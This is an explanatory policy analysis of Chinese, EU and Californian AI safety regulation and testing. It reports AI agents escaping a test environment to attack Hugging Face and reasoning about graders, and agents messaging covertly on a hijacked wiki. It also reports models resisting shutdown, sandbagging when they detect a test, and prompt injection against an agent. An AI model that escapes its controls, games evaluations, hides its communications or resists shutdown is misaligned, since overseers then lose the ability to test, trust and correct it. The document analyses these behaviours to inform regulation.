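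The state could therefore have argued that the deception clause applied. It would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just breaking through its controls, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The second seems easier to prove. The officials' reading is reasonable, but the law doesn't require it.

Lawmakers deliberately wrote the other clauses to require actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists narrower definitions of some incident categories among the changes made to address opposition to the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. The head of a company that sells AI control systems told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI now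 wants California to require would raise costs for smaller rivals, but might also be necessary.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duty to report serious incidents in Europe begins once a model is on the market. OpenAI can therefore argue that its unreleased model was exempt. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents using that model joined the attack and copied some private test data, so if it was already on the EU market, OpenAI may have had to report the model's role to the Commission.

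OpenAI did report a separate incident to the Commission. Earlier in the year, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to exchange messages. The Commission has had a standard form for reporting serious incidents since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), but it would not say when OpenAI sent its report. Outside researchers found the wiki posts before OpenAI or any regulator did, and even a good form and a short deadline are of little use until someone notices the incident.

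If a Chinese laboratory had run the same test, the Interim Measures would not have applied, because the main model wasn't a public service. The filing test for chatbots would not have examined how the agents behaved either. China's May 2026 policy on agents is more relevant, since it names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It is unclear whether the policy covers an agent that a company is only testing. CNA reports that a mandatory safety standard for agents is still being prepared.

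Little public evidence shows how often such escapes happen in China. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED reported in July that no Chinese developer had disclosed one, but noted that this doesn't mean none had happened. In August, Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, CNA reports. A foreign government's testers found this problem without help from Chinese reporting rules.

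### What capability tests miss

OpenAI was already running the kind of test that frontier safety frameworks call for, on a threat named in SB 53. The test measured whether the models could hack, but the more urgent problem was that they went outside their assigned task. A test for one danger can easily miss another, and developers tend to concentrate on the dangers in their own frameworks. Chinese providers can likewise miss dangers outside their list of 31 risks.

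Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that agents that pooled their work could do far more than any one of them alone. Its hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those scores could wrongly suggest a clear limit to the models' ability. A company that tests agents separately may therefore underestimate what they can do if users, or the agents themselves, later pool their work.

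Results also depend on which tests are chosen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's selection, which included private tests, it resembled GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 44 percent to 78 on a private CAISI programming test. The two tests measure different skills, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely only on tests the developer has picked. DeepSeek's choice made its model look stronger, but a developer that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could choose tests that made its model look weaker.

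A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents often reasoned about how the test would be marked. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed they would also be marked on how they had found it. In many cases, this belief led them to keep attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's agents were trying to score higher. A model with a reason to look harmless could use the same kind of reasoning to score low on purpose, and its developer might then conclude that it was below the threshold. There is no sign in OpenAI's account that this happened in July. But if a model can work out how people will judge it, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

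Capability tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been given too little time, the wrong tools or too few attempts. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a realistic test can be dangerous, because testers often have to remove the safeguards that normally restrain the model.

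### An open-weight model without its safeguards

Suppose a developer publishes a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons, and someone retrains a copy so that it no longer refuses. The Chinese content test would have shown the regulator how well the original refused, but revealed very little about what the model could do without those refusals. A capability test with the safeguards off is much more useful here, if the developer runs it before publishing the weights.

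Whether the law requires such a test depends largely on compute, and Europe's lower threshold could cover open-weight Chinese models that California's misses.

CAISI's jailbreak result suggests that a bad actor might not need to retrain some models. In later evaluations, CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models tend to trail the best American ones by about eight months, and Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could therefore be available for anyone to download within a year, which gives a rough idea of how much time governments have to prepare. The lag may differ between skills. NIST reports that Kimi K3 outperforms GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model as of June 2026, on cyber tasks.

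After a model's release, probably nobody would have to tell a regulator about a privately modified copy. If an attack followed, investigators might not know which model the attacker had used.

Weaker restrictions can also help defenders. According to CNA, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A rule that blocked discussion of attacks in every model would have made that investigation harder.

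### A powerful model used only inside its developer

Finally, suppose a company uses an unreleased model for six months to write its code and run its experiments. The model sometimes hides mistakes from the staff who supervise it, but it never attacks anyone. The Interim Measures don't apply, and the EU's duties probably don't either until the company brings the model to market.

Of the three laws, only California's clearly deals with this case. It requires summaries of internal risk, usually every quarter, and has a clause on deception. But the company decides how to look for deception, and SB 53 gives the state office that receives the summaries no power to run its own test or switch off the model.

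A quarterly summary can also be too slow. Only about eight weeks passed between the first missed sign at OpenAI and the company's public disclosure of the attack. The state could have had warning from a summary sent at the end of June, but only if the people writing it had heard about the agent in May and understood why it mattered.

SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, which may offer the best chance of exposing a company that wants to hide a problem. This protection is less likely to help when the people who see the first signs don't realise how serious they are or don't tell the right colleagues, as happened at OpenAI.

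Nobody outside the companies knows how common such problems are. Under the officials' reading of the law, California's first combined incident figures would leave out even the attack on Hugging Face.

| Harm | China: would a required test reveal it? | China: who would know and could act? | EU and California: would a required test reveal it? | EU and California: who would know and could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
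| Political rumour or call to protest | Often, but not for a new event | The provider and the CAC; either can stop the service | California requires no test; EU risk assessments might reveal it | Mainly the company; the Commission can act against the largest services |
| Chatbot helping with a biological weapon | Only if the provider includes such questions | The provider, then the CAC | Probably, if the law covers the model | The developer; the Commission can restrict the model; California may hear only after harm |
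| Agent escaping during testing | No | The developer; the CAC has no clear power under the service rules | Not reliably | The developer or the victim; the Commission's power is disputed; California can sue |
| Open-weight model with safeguards removed | No | The CAC can act against a public service, but not a private copy | The ability perhaps, if the law covers the original model | Possibly nobody; no one can recall the copies |
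| Model used only inside its developer | No | The developer | Perhaps in California, through the developer's own assessment; probably no test in the EU | The developer; California gets a confidential summary and can sue |

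## Catastrophic risk in Chinese frameworks and standards

China's pre-launch tests for chatbots don't explicitly cover weapons or escaping agents, but Chinese officials have been writing about these dangers since February 2024. Nearly all of this writing is guidance without legal force. China is preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents, which may become the first exception.

### The clause of February 2024

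TC260, a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, published the forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025 in February 2024. One sentence in its general provisions dealt with long-term risks. It required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. California enacted a similar list in SB 53 about a year and a half later.

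The document set out how a company should assess its service before filing, although it was not a national standard. The company had to record a result for each provision in chapters 5 to 8, but the sentence on long-term risks was in chapter 4. A company therefore had to account for its keyword library but could complete the assessment without recording anything about self-replication.

The main text and risk list of GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025, contain no such clause. A likely explanation is that the drafters wanted the standard to contain things a company could check, and nobody had written a check for self-replication. TC260 was probably still interested in these dangers, since it had by then published a separate framework that covered them in more detail. Dropping the sentence made little practical difference because no test depended on it, but the standard that companies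 follow when preparing a filing has no explicit reminder of these dangers.

### Loss of control in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released version 1.0 of the separate framework, the AI Safety Governance Framework, on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

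Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. If AI improves gradually, officials can wait for early signs of trouble before writing rules, but after a sudden leap those rules might come too late.

Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. NDTV reports that an expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website explained this principle as a guard against threats to human survival and development. That is very close to the extinction framing, though it comes from a commentary on a voluntary document.

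Both versions also cover the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Version 2.0 is better evidence of their views than of what companies do.

### Version 3.0 and recent incidents

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. 千龙网, a Beijing news site, reports in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that the CAC guided the work and that the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft the text.

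Earlier versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* described loss of control mainly as a future possibility. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make AI better. It urges vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

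A separate box describes behaviour that has already occurred. Some models resisted shutdown and changed or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face.

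The document attributes these examples to industry reports, so Chinese regulators seem to be learning about loss of control partly from foreign developers' disclosures. This is an argument for disclosure laws, because they can also benefit governments that don't have them.

Version 3.0 lists human survival among the things that need protection, but the same introductory passage makes promoting innovation the first priority. The passage also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk, though this call does not itself set a norm that developers must follow.

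The section on loss of control has political support. In a July 2026 speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), President Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse of AI. The framework repeats this list almost word for word. MIRI is an American group worried about extinction from AI, so it has reason to collect encouraging statements, but the similarity is plain from the two texts.

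#### Stability in the same document

TC260's framework covers catastrophic risks but keeps the committee's older concerns. It gives "illegal information" as the harmful result when attackers get a model past its safeguards, where a Western developer would more likely have mentioned a weapon. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

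A commentator for the South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that other entries cover threats to the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and information cocoons, in which people see only what they already like. He finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in America, plus many that American documents leave out. In his view, Americans worry that technology will escape human control, while China worries that it will escape the order of state and society.

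This describes the document well, but a long list of risks doesn't show which ones officials would deal with first. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently.

### What version 3.0 expects of developers before release

The framework is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Officials could therefore expect developers to follow its recommendations, much as they do with the recommended standard used in filing.

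Under version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. Assessment would combine the company's own tests with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to an official researcher in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website. Testers should also update the tests as the technology changes. In principle, this gives outsiders a larger part than California's SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe its use of third parties.

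The same report suggests that much of the testing doesn't exist yet. An official from the CAC's data and technology centre said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Tests of safeguards would help against someone seeking a weapon, but they don't replace evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

#### Grading risks by use and intelligence

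The strictness of safeguards should depend on the grade of the risk. TC260 bases the grade on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. An appendix sets out five grades, for which industries are meant to write more detailed rules, according to OhmyNews.

Including intelligence brings China closer to the Western approach, because it relates to what a model can do. The scale of use is closer to the older Chinese concern with audience. A very capable model that a laboratory gives to only fifty of its researchers would rate high on intelligence and low on scale, and the people applying the grades would have to decide which mattered more. Low scale offers little reassurance if the danger is that the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control.

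#### Rules for agents

A second appendix covers the risks of AI agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also recommends that companies cancel a retired agent's credentials and shut down any processes the agent left running. OhmyNews compares this process to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

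For example, a company might use an agent to pay its bills. The agent could read invoices but not change a supplier's bank details, and a person would have to approve every large payment. If someone hid a false instruction in an invoice, the agent might try to follow it but still couldn't send the money.

Separate identities and narrow permissions would prevent many ordinary accidents. Mondaq describes a case in which an administrator's agent remembers a login, and an ordinary user persuades the agent to create an unauthorised account with it. These measures would make that much harder.

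The agent rules in Version 3.0 are less reliable against an agent that looks for ways around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Human approval works only if the agent cannot act without it. Version 3.0 seems to recognise the problem in its box on recent incidents, and its rules would at least make an escape harder to carry out and easier to trace.

The framework also supports regulatory sandboxes, trial schemes in which officials let companies test new products under supervision. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes have entry criteria for each field and conditions for exempting companies from liability. A sandbox could let regulators see a risky agent before the public does. But exempting a company from liability also weakens its reason to be careful, so the sandbox's safety depends on how well officials supervise it.

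### What is binding and what may become so

The table shows the status of each official measure. Only the Cybersecurity Law is a statute, and its new AI clause does very little by itself.

| Measure | Latest known stage | Force on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergency Response Plan | Released February 2025 | Mainly directs officials |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | Issued September 2025 | Voluntary |
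| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force since January 2026 | Binding, but the AI clause adds no new duties |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Policy document |
| Mandatory standard for agent safety | Being drafted in September 2026 | None yet |
| General AI law | Under research in August 2026 | None yet |

#### Emergencies and the Cybersecurity Law

The emergency plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing mass monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. This is plausible, but the same list includes network data security, and a large data leak needn't kill anyone. The plan shows that officials expect AI emergencies, but not how severe they expect them to be.

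The emergency guidelines are more specific. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they follow the four phases of China's general emergency system, from prevention to recovery. A provider could use them to prepare for a cyberattack carried out with its model, or for tampering with the model itself. But they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

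The amended Cybersecurity Law contains new language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Concordia AI concludes that this language signals continued attention from policymakers but adds no legal requirements. Officials could cite it to justify later rules, but it does not itself require developers to test whether their models could help someone build weapons.

#### From a policy on agents to a mandatory standard

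The CAC issued the May 2026 policy with China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say over them. Developers should be able to intervene when an agent misbehaves and recover afterwards.

The policy's phrase "operational loss of control" probably means something more modest than the scenario in the Governance Framework, although the two sound alike. It appears beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which are familiar computer security problems. An agent that deletes the wrong database is out of control in this sense, even if it does not seek power or copy itself.

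Since then, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, has described something closer to the Hugging Face attack. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The CAC also flagged risks from combining AI with biology around this time, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

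The planned mandatory standard matters most, because companies can decline to follow a recommended one. Standard setters had approved the project by 30 July 2026, when they also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). In mid-September the mandatory standard was still being drafted, and Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

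Earlier work gives some idea of what it might contain. Concern about agents grew after Chinese cybersecurity authorities and senior officials warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In *AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up standards already in preparation. A later Chinese report proposed eight new standards, including ones for testing agents and for several agents working together. The report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

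A mandatory standard along these lines would give China a binding rule on what AI systems do, in addition to its rules on what they tell people. It still wouldn't cover a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, because the chatbot isn't acting as an agent. A standard for products also might not apply to an agent that a laboratory is only testing.

A general AI law could cover both cases, but it is much further off. In August 2026, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, NDTV reports. Research is an early stage of lawmaking, and it doesn't show whether the law would address catastrophic risk.

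Chinese officials may be most willing to act on catastrophic risk when the danger comes from abroad. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. His worry is reasonable, but it leads more naturally to stronger defences than to tests of Chinese models.

### What Chinese developers promise and publish

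Chinese companies have made some promises that go beyond the law. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards, including by trying to make them misbehave.

An updated version in July 2025 called for better assessment of the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The wording is so vague that almost any test could satisfy it. The pledges Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and repair, but they don't include a promise like the one made in Seoul to hold back a model that is too risky.

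#### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western frontier safety framework. The laboratory hoped other developers would adopt it. According to the Standardization Administration of China, the laboratory also helped draft the February 2024 document with the clause on long-term risks.

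The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger it covers, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The developer should estimate a model's abilities before training, test them before release and monitor the model afterwards.

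One of the framework's red lines for biology, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Read literally, this line might rule out a good biology tutor, so the framework needs measurements to apply it. It recommends benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. But a model can do well on such a test without being much help in a laboratory, so a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do a task, would be better evidence.

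In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory also applied the lines to leading models. It found that no model had crossed a red line or the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. Most models had also crossed the yellow line for persuasion, the danger on its list closest to the CAC's usual concern with public opinion.

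These results are for models from 2025, which more capable ones have since replaced. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks. The following month it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter. Concordia and the laboratory use different measures, so this doesn't mean that any model crossed one of the laboratory's red lines.

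Developers themselves publish much less. An earlier count by Concordia reportedly found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Developers may run more tests than they publish. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments, but the Chinese commitments let companies decide whether to publish them.

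## Could content-security enforcement be turned to catastrophic risk

Chinese developers can keep their tests for dangerous capabilities private, or skip them, but they can't normally launch a public chatbot until the CAC accepts a filing for it. Zhang and colleagues propose that the CAC accept a filing only if the company has adopted a frontier safety framework and the model has passed dangerous-capability evaluations. China already has most of the legal power it would need to do this for public chatbots. It has much less of the expertise, and its legal power doesn't extend to models that a company uses only internally.

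### Where the additions would enter the filing

The proposal adds one document and one set of tests to steps that companies already go through.

| Stage | What happens now | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company describes its training data, annotation rules and monitoring | A frontier safety framework |
| Company's own tests | The company checks the model for 31 risks | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
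| Official review | Officials test the chatbot, mainly for content | Acceptance also depends on the framework and the evaluations |
| After launch | The provider monitors use and corrects bad answers | Further evaluations, and the safeguards promised in the framework |

The framework would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities and a safeguard for each. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations for the tests. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at thresholds that officials set.

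Passing would have to mean something different than it does in the content test, where 90 percent acceptable answers is enough. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might still be safe to offer with strong filters, or only to vetted laboratories. A sensible rule would withhold acceptance if a model has reached a threshold and the company lacks the matching safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues fit all this into China's system for natural disasters and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law divides that system into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The safety framework belongs to prevention, because the company decides in advance what it will do. The evaluations belong to monitoring, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to earthquake early-warning sensors. In the response phase, the company would restrict the model and report to the authorities. In recovery,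 it would investigate what went wrong and rehearse for the next emergency.

This makes the proposal easier for Chinese officials to accept, but the comparison with earthquakes makes capability tests look more objective than they are. Unlike a seismometer reading, the result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries, and the tester would often be a company that wants to launch its product.

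Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that China could extend its security assessment to capabilities without a new legal theory. China would only need standards that define what triggers a review and what evidence companies must file. The article also recommends tighter control of changes made after filing, since retraining a model or connecting it to new tools could take it past a threshold.

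This seems right for public chatbots, especially since the CAC turned its registry into something like a licence without a new law. But a new standard couldn't cover a biology model that a company sells to a dozen laboratories, because the filing duty applies only to services that are offered to the public and can influence opinion. Covering it would take new legislation, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

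### What the CAC could reuse

The CAC's most useful asset is its access to models before launch. Officials already get test accounts with the company's extra moderation switched off, which people who test for dangerous capabilities also want. But those testers would need more than a chat window. A serious test of hacking ability, for example, requires tools, many attempts, and ideally a version of the model that the company hasn't trained to refuse.

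The CAC could withhold acceptance over catastrophic risks without any change to its powers. The question banks would be harder to adapt. A multiple-choice test of hazardous biology would fit the present format, but companies now write their own questions. It would be unwise to have hundreds of them compile detailed questions about making pathogens. A state laboratory could keep a single secret bank instead, which would also make it harder for companies to train their models on the test.

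Providers already have to monitor what users type, and this monitoring can help stop serious misuse. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has used continuous monitoring to stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. But a keyword list would catch someone who types the name of a nerve agent, and probably miss someone who splits the same request into ten innocent-looking chemistry questions. Staff who review political content are unlikely to notice the pattern either.

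China also has channels for reporting and responding to incidents, although its emergency guidelines for generative AI are voluntary. After more than 1,200 filings, many companies have staff who know how to assemble evidence and deal with officials, but their experience is mostly in subjects other than catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in the Chinese industry as still focused mainly on existing issues such as American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright.

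Leading Chinese AI companies also publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but few have shown that they can produce this kind of evidence by launch, when the proposal would require it.

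### What China would have to build

The best evidence that China has the necessary expertise is in cyber offence. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. Part of the test measured how often amateurs could get complete attack code.

The CAICT test comes close to measuring what a frontier evaluation should, because a model that enables amateurs to carry out attacks adds more danger than one that saves an expert a few hours. However, complete code may still fail against a well-defended network. The test also had no formal connection to filing. A model could be high risk on CAICT's scale and still meet every requirement of the content standard.

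The draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that officials are starting to write capability thresholds themselves. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. Someone would have to measure those success rates to apply the ban, and the CAC could use the same measurements before a domestic launch.

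There is less evidence on biology. The Shanghai evaluations cover it, but an institute's ability to run a benchmark doesn't mean a regulator's staff could judge whether a laboratory study was sound. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote in July 2026 that the government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities", citing the release of two powerful open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, without any visible scrutiny. This is an outsider's impression, and companies do talk to regulators informally.

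By then, Chinese authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark for large models. But *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as addressing concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are very different from pathogen risks.

Testing agents over long tasks would need different equipment from testing chatbots. An agent might work for ten hours in a simulated company network, and someone would then have to read its logs to see whether it had tried to leave the network. The mandatory standard for agents may eventually require tests like this, but officials would have little practice with them because the present filing process is built around questions and answers.

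The evidence is weakest on protecting weights from theft. The content standard tells providers to keep training computers separate from those that serve users, and CAICT's report lists the security of AI infrastructure among the unsolved problems. The export draft would require companies to get a licence before sending certain weights abroad, but it would not protect those weights from theft. Even a company that plans to publish its weights has reason to protect them until it has tested the model, because finding that the model is too dangerous to publish would be of little use if someone had already stolen a copy.

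The last gap is that a condition on filing would not cover training or internal use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned standards that would apply from development onward, but gives no date for them. Unless such standards become binding and cover models that are never released to the public, the CAC would have no more power over an escape during testing than it has now.

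### How quickly agencies acted on OpenClaw

China's response to OpenClaw in early 2026 gives some idea of how fast its agencies can act on a danger unrelated to political content. The agent, developed by an Austrian programmer, can clear a user's inbox or book a restaurant on its own, but it needs unusually broad access to private data.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February. On 10 March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and trick the agent into leaking information (CGTN, 2026). CNCERT also warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data.

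Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some banned employees from installing it on office computers, while others only required prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central bank also issued a warning about AI in finance. A notice to industrial firms, carried by Huanqiu, warned that OpenClaw might ignore an operator's legitimate orders and halt a production line.

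On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published recommendations for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260 opened a consultation on its own draft on 31 March, three weeks after CNCERT's alert (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*).

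Three weeks is fast for any government, and officials didn't need a content rule to act. But most of these measures were advice, and the firmest ones relied on the state's position as an owner or employer, which makes it much easier to tell a state bank what to install than Alibaba what it may release.

The agencies were also reacting to faults that people could already see. One user had complained that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages. The OpenClaw episode is good evidence that China can respond to visible dangers. But a dangerous-capability evaluation has to find a problem before any user does, and the episode is only weak evidence that China could do that.

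### Too many filings and too many ministries

The CAC may not have the staff for harder tests. According to lawyers, it was already struggling with filings in 2024, and another 133 services completed the process in September and October 2026. If each had needed an uplift study with 40 participants, officials would have had to judge 133 studies, and companies would have had to recruit 5,320 people in two months.

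Regulators could test far fewer models. Only four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters by late October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A size threshold like that, with some way to add smaller specialised models, would leave few enough for a small expert team to handle. But an overworked agency might still make the tests easier instead of hiring the experts. According to Bit Wise, the CAC relaxed its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024, partly because it couldn't keep up with the applications.

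Outside testers could help, but they might not be neutral. A ChinaTalk contributor points out that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government has a stake in the AI race.

It is also unclear which ministry would be in charge. A 2018 security assessment for new internet technologies also involved the police, and an early draft of the Interim Measures referred to it. The CAC later became the only agency responsible for filing. Since then, the commerce and science ministries have drafted the most detailed capability thresholds, but for exports. If each ministry ran its own test, three might review a company's hacking tools while no one checked for dangerous biological capabilities.

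Chinese agencies can cooperate, as three of them did on the May 2026 policy on AI agents. But Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the policy was also meant to promote the industry, and agencies can agree on promotion more easily than on who can refuse a launch.

### The pull of growth

While central agencies were warning about OpenClaw, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that built on it. Shares in MiniMax, which had launched an OpenClaw-based agent, had risen nearly 640 percent in the two months since its listing, according to The Star. A regulator that blocked such a company's next model would anger investors and city officials to prevent a harm that might never occur.

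Chinese regulators sometimes put preventing harm ahead of growth, as the CAC did when it delayed chatbots in 2023. But officials had worried about that harm for years. They might be less firm about a biological risk that they know mainly from foreign reports.

Officials could also be too cautious. In July 2026 four ChinaTalk contributors estimated what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. On average, they gave a 45 percent chance to a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies would get access first, about 33 percent to an ordinary release with little interference, and about 23 percent to the state keeping the model secret. These are guesses, and the individual estimates for a staged release ranged from 25 to 65 percent. In their scenario for a staged release, officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be responsible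 for approving it.

### Secrecy and censorship

If the CAC tested models for dangerous capabilities, it would have some good reasons to keep the results private, since a detailed account of how a model helps with nerve agents would be useful to an attacker. But if it kept everything secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were strict or just a formality.

The CAC could publish the thresholds, the methods and a short summary of each result without revealing much. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published results for leading models, so this is possible in China. Foreign researchers can also test Chinese open-weight models themselves, as British testers did with Kimi K3. They could check much less if Chinese companies kept their best models closed. According to Hogue-Spears, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in summer 2026 to discuss restricting foreign access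 to their most advanced models.

The objection about censorship is harder to answer, because a secret biological risk would give officials one more pretext for refusing a chatbot. One reply is that the CAC can already refuse public chatbots over their content, so another ground would add little to its power over them.

That reply holds only while the tests stay within the present filing. Safety would improve most if official approval were extended to the release of weights and to internal models, both of which are mostly outside the content rules today. But if the CAC had to approve every release of weights, it could demand political changes to models that researchers now publish without approval. Closer monitoring for dangerous questions would also give providers more information about users who ask political ones.

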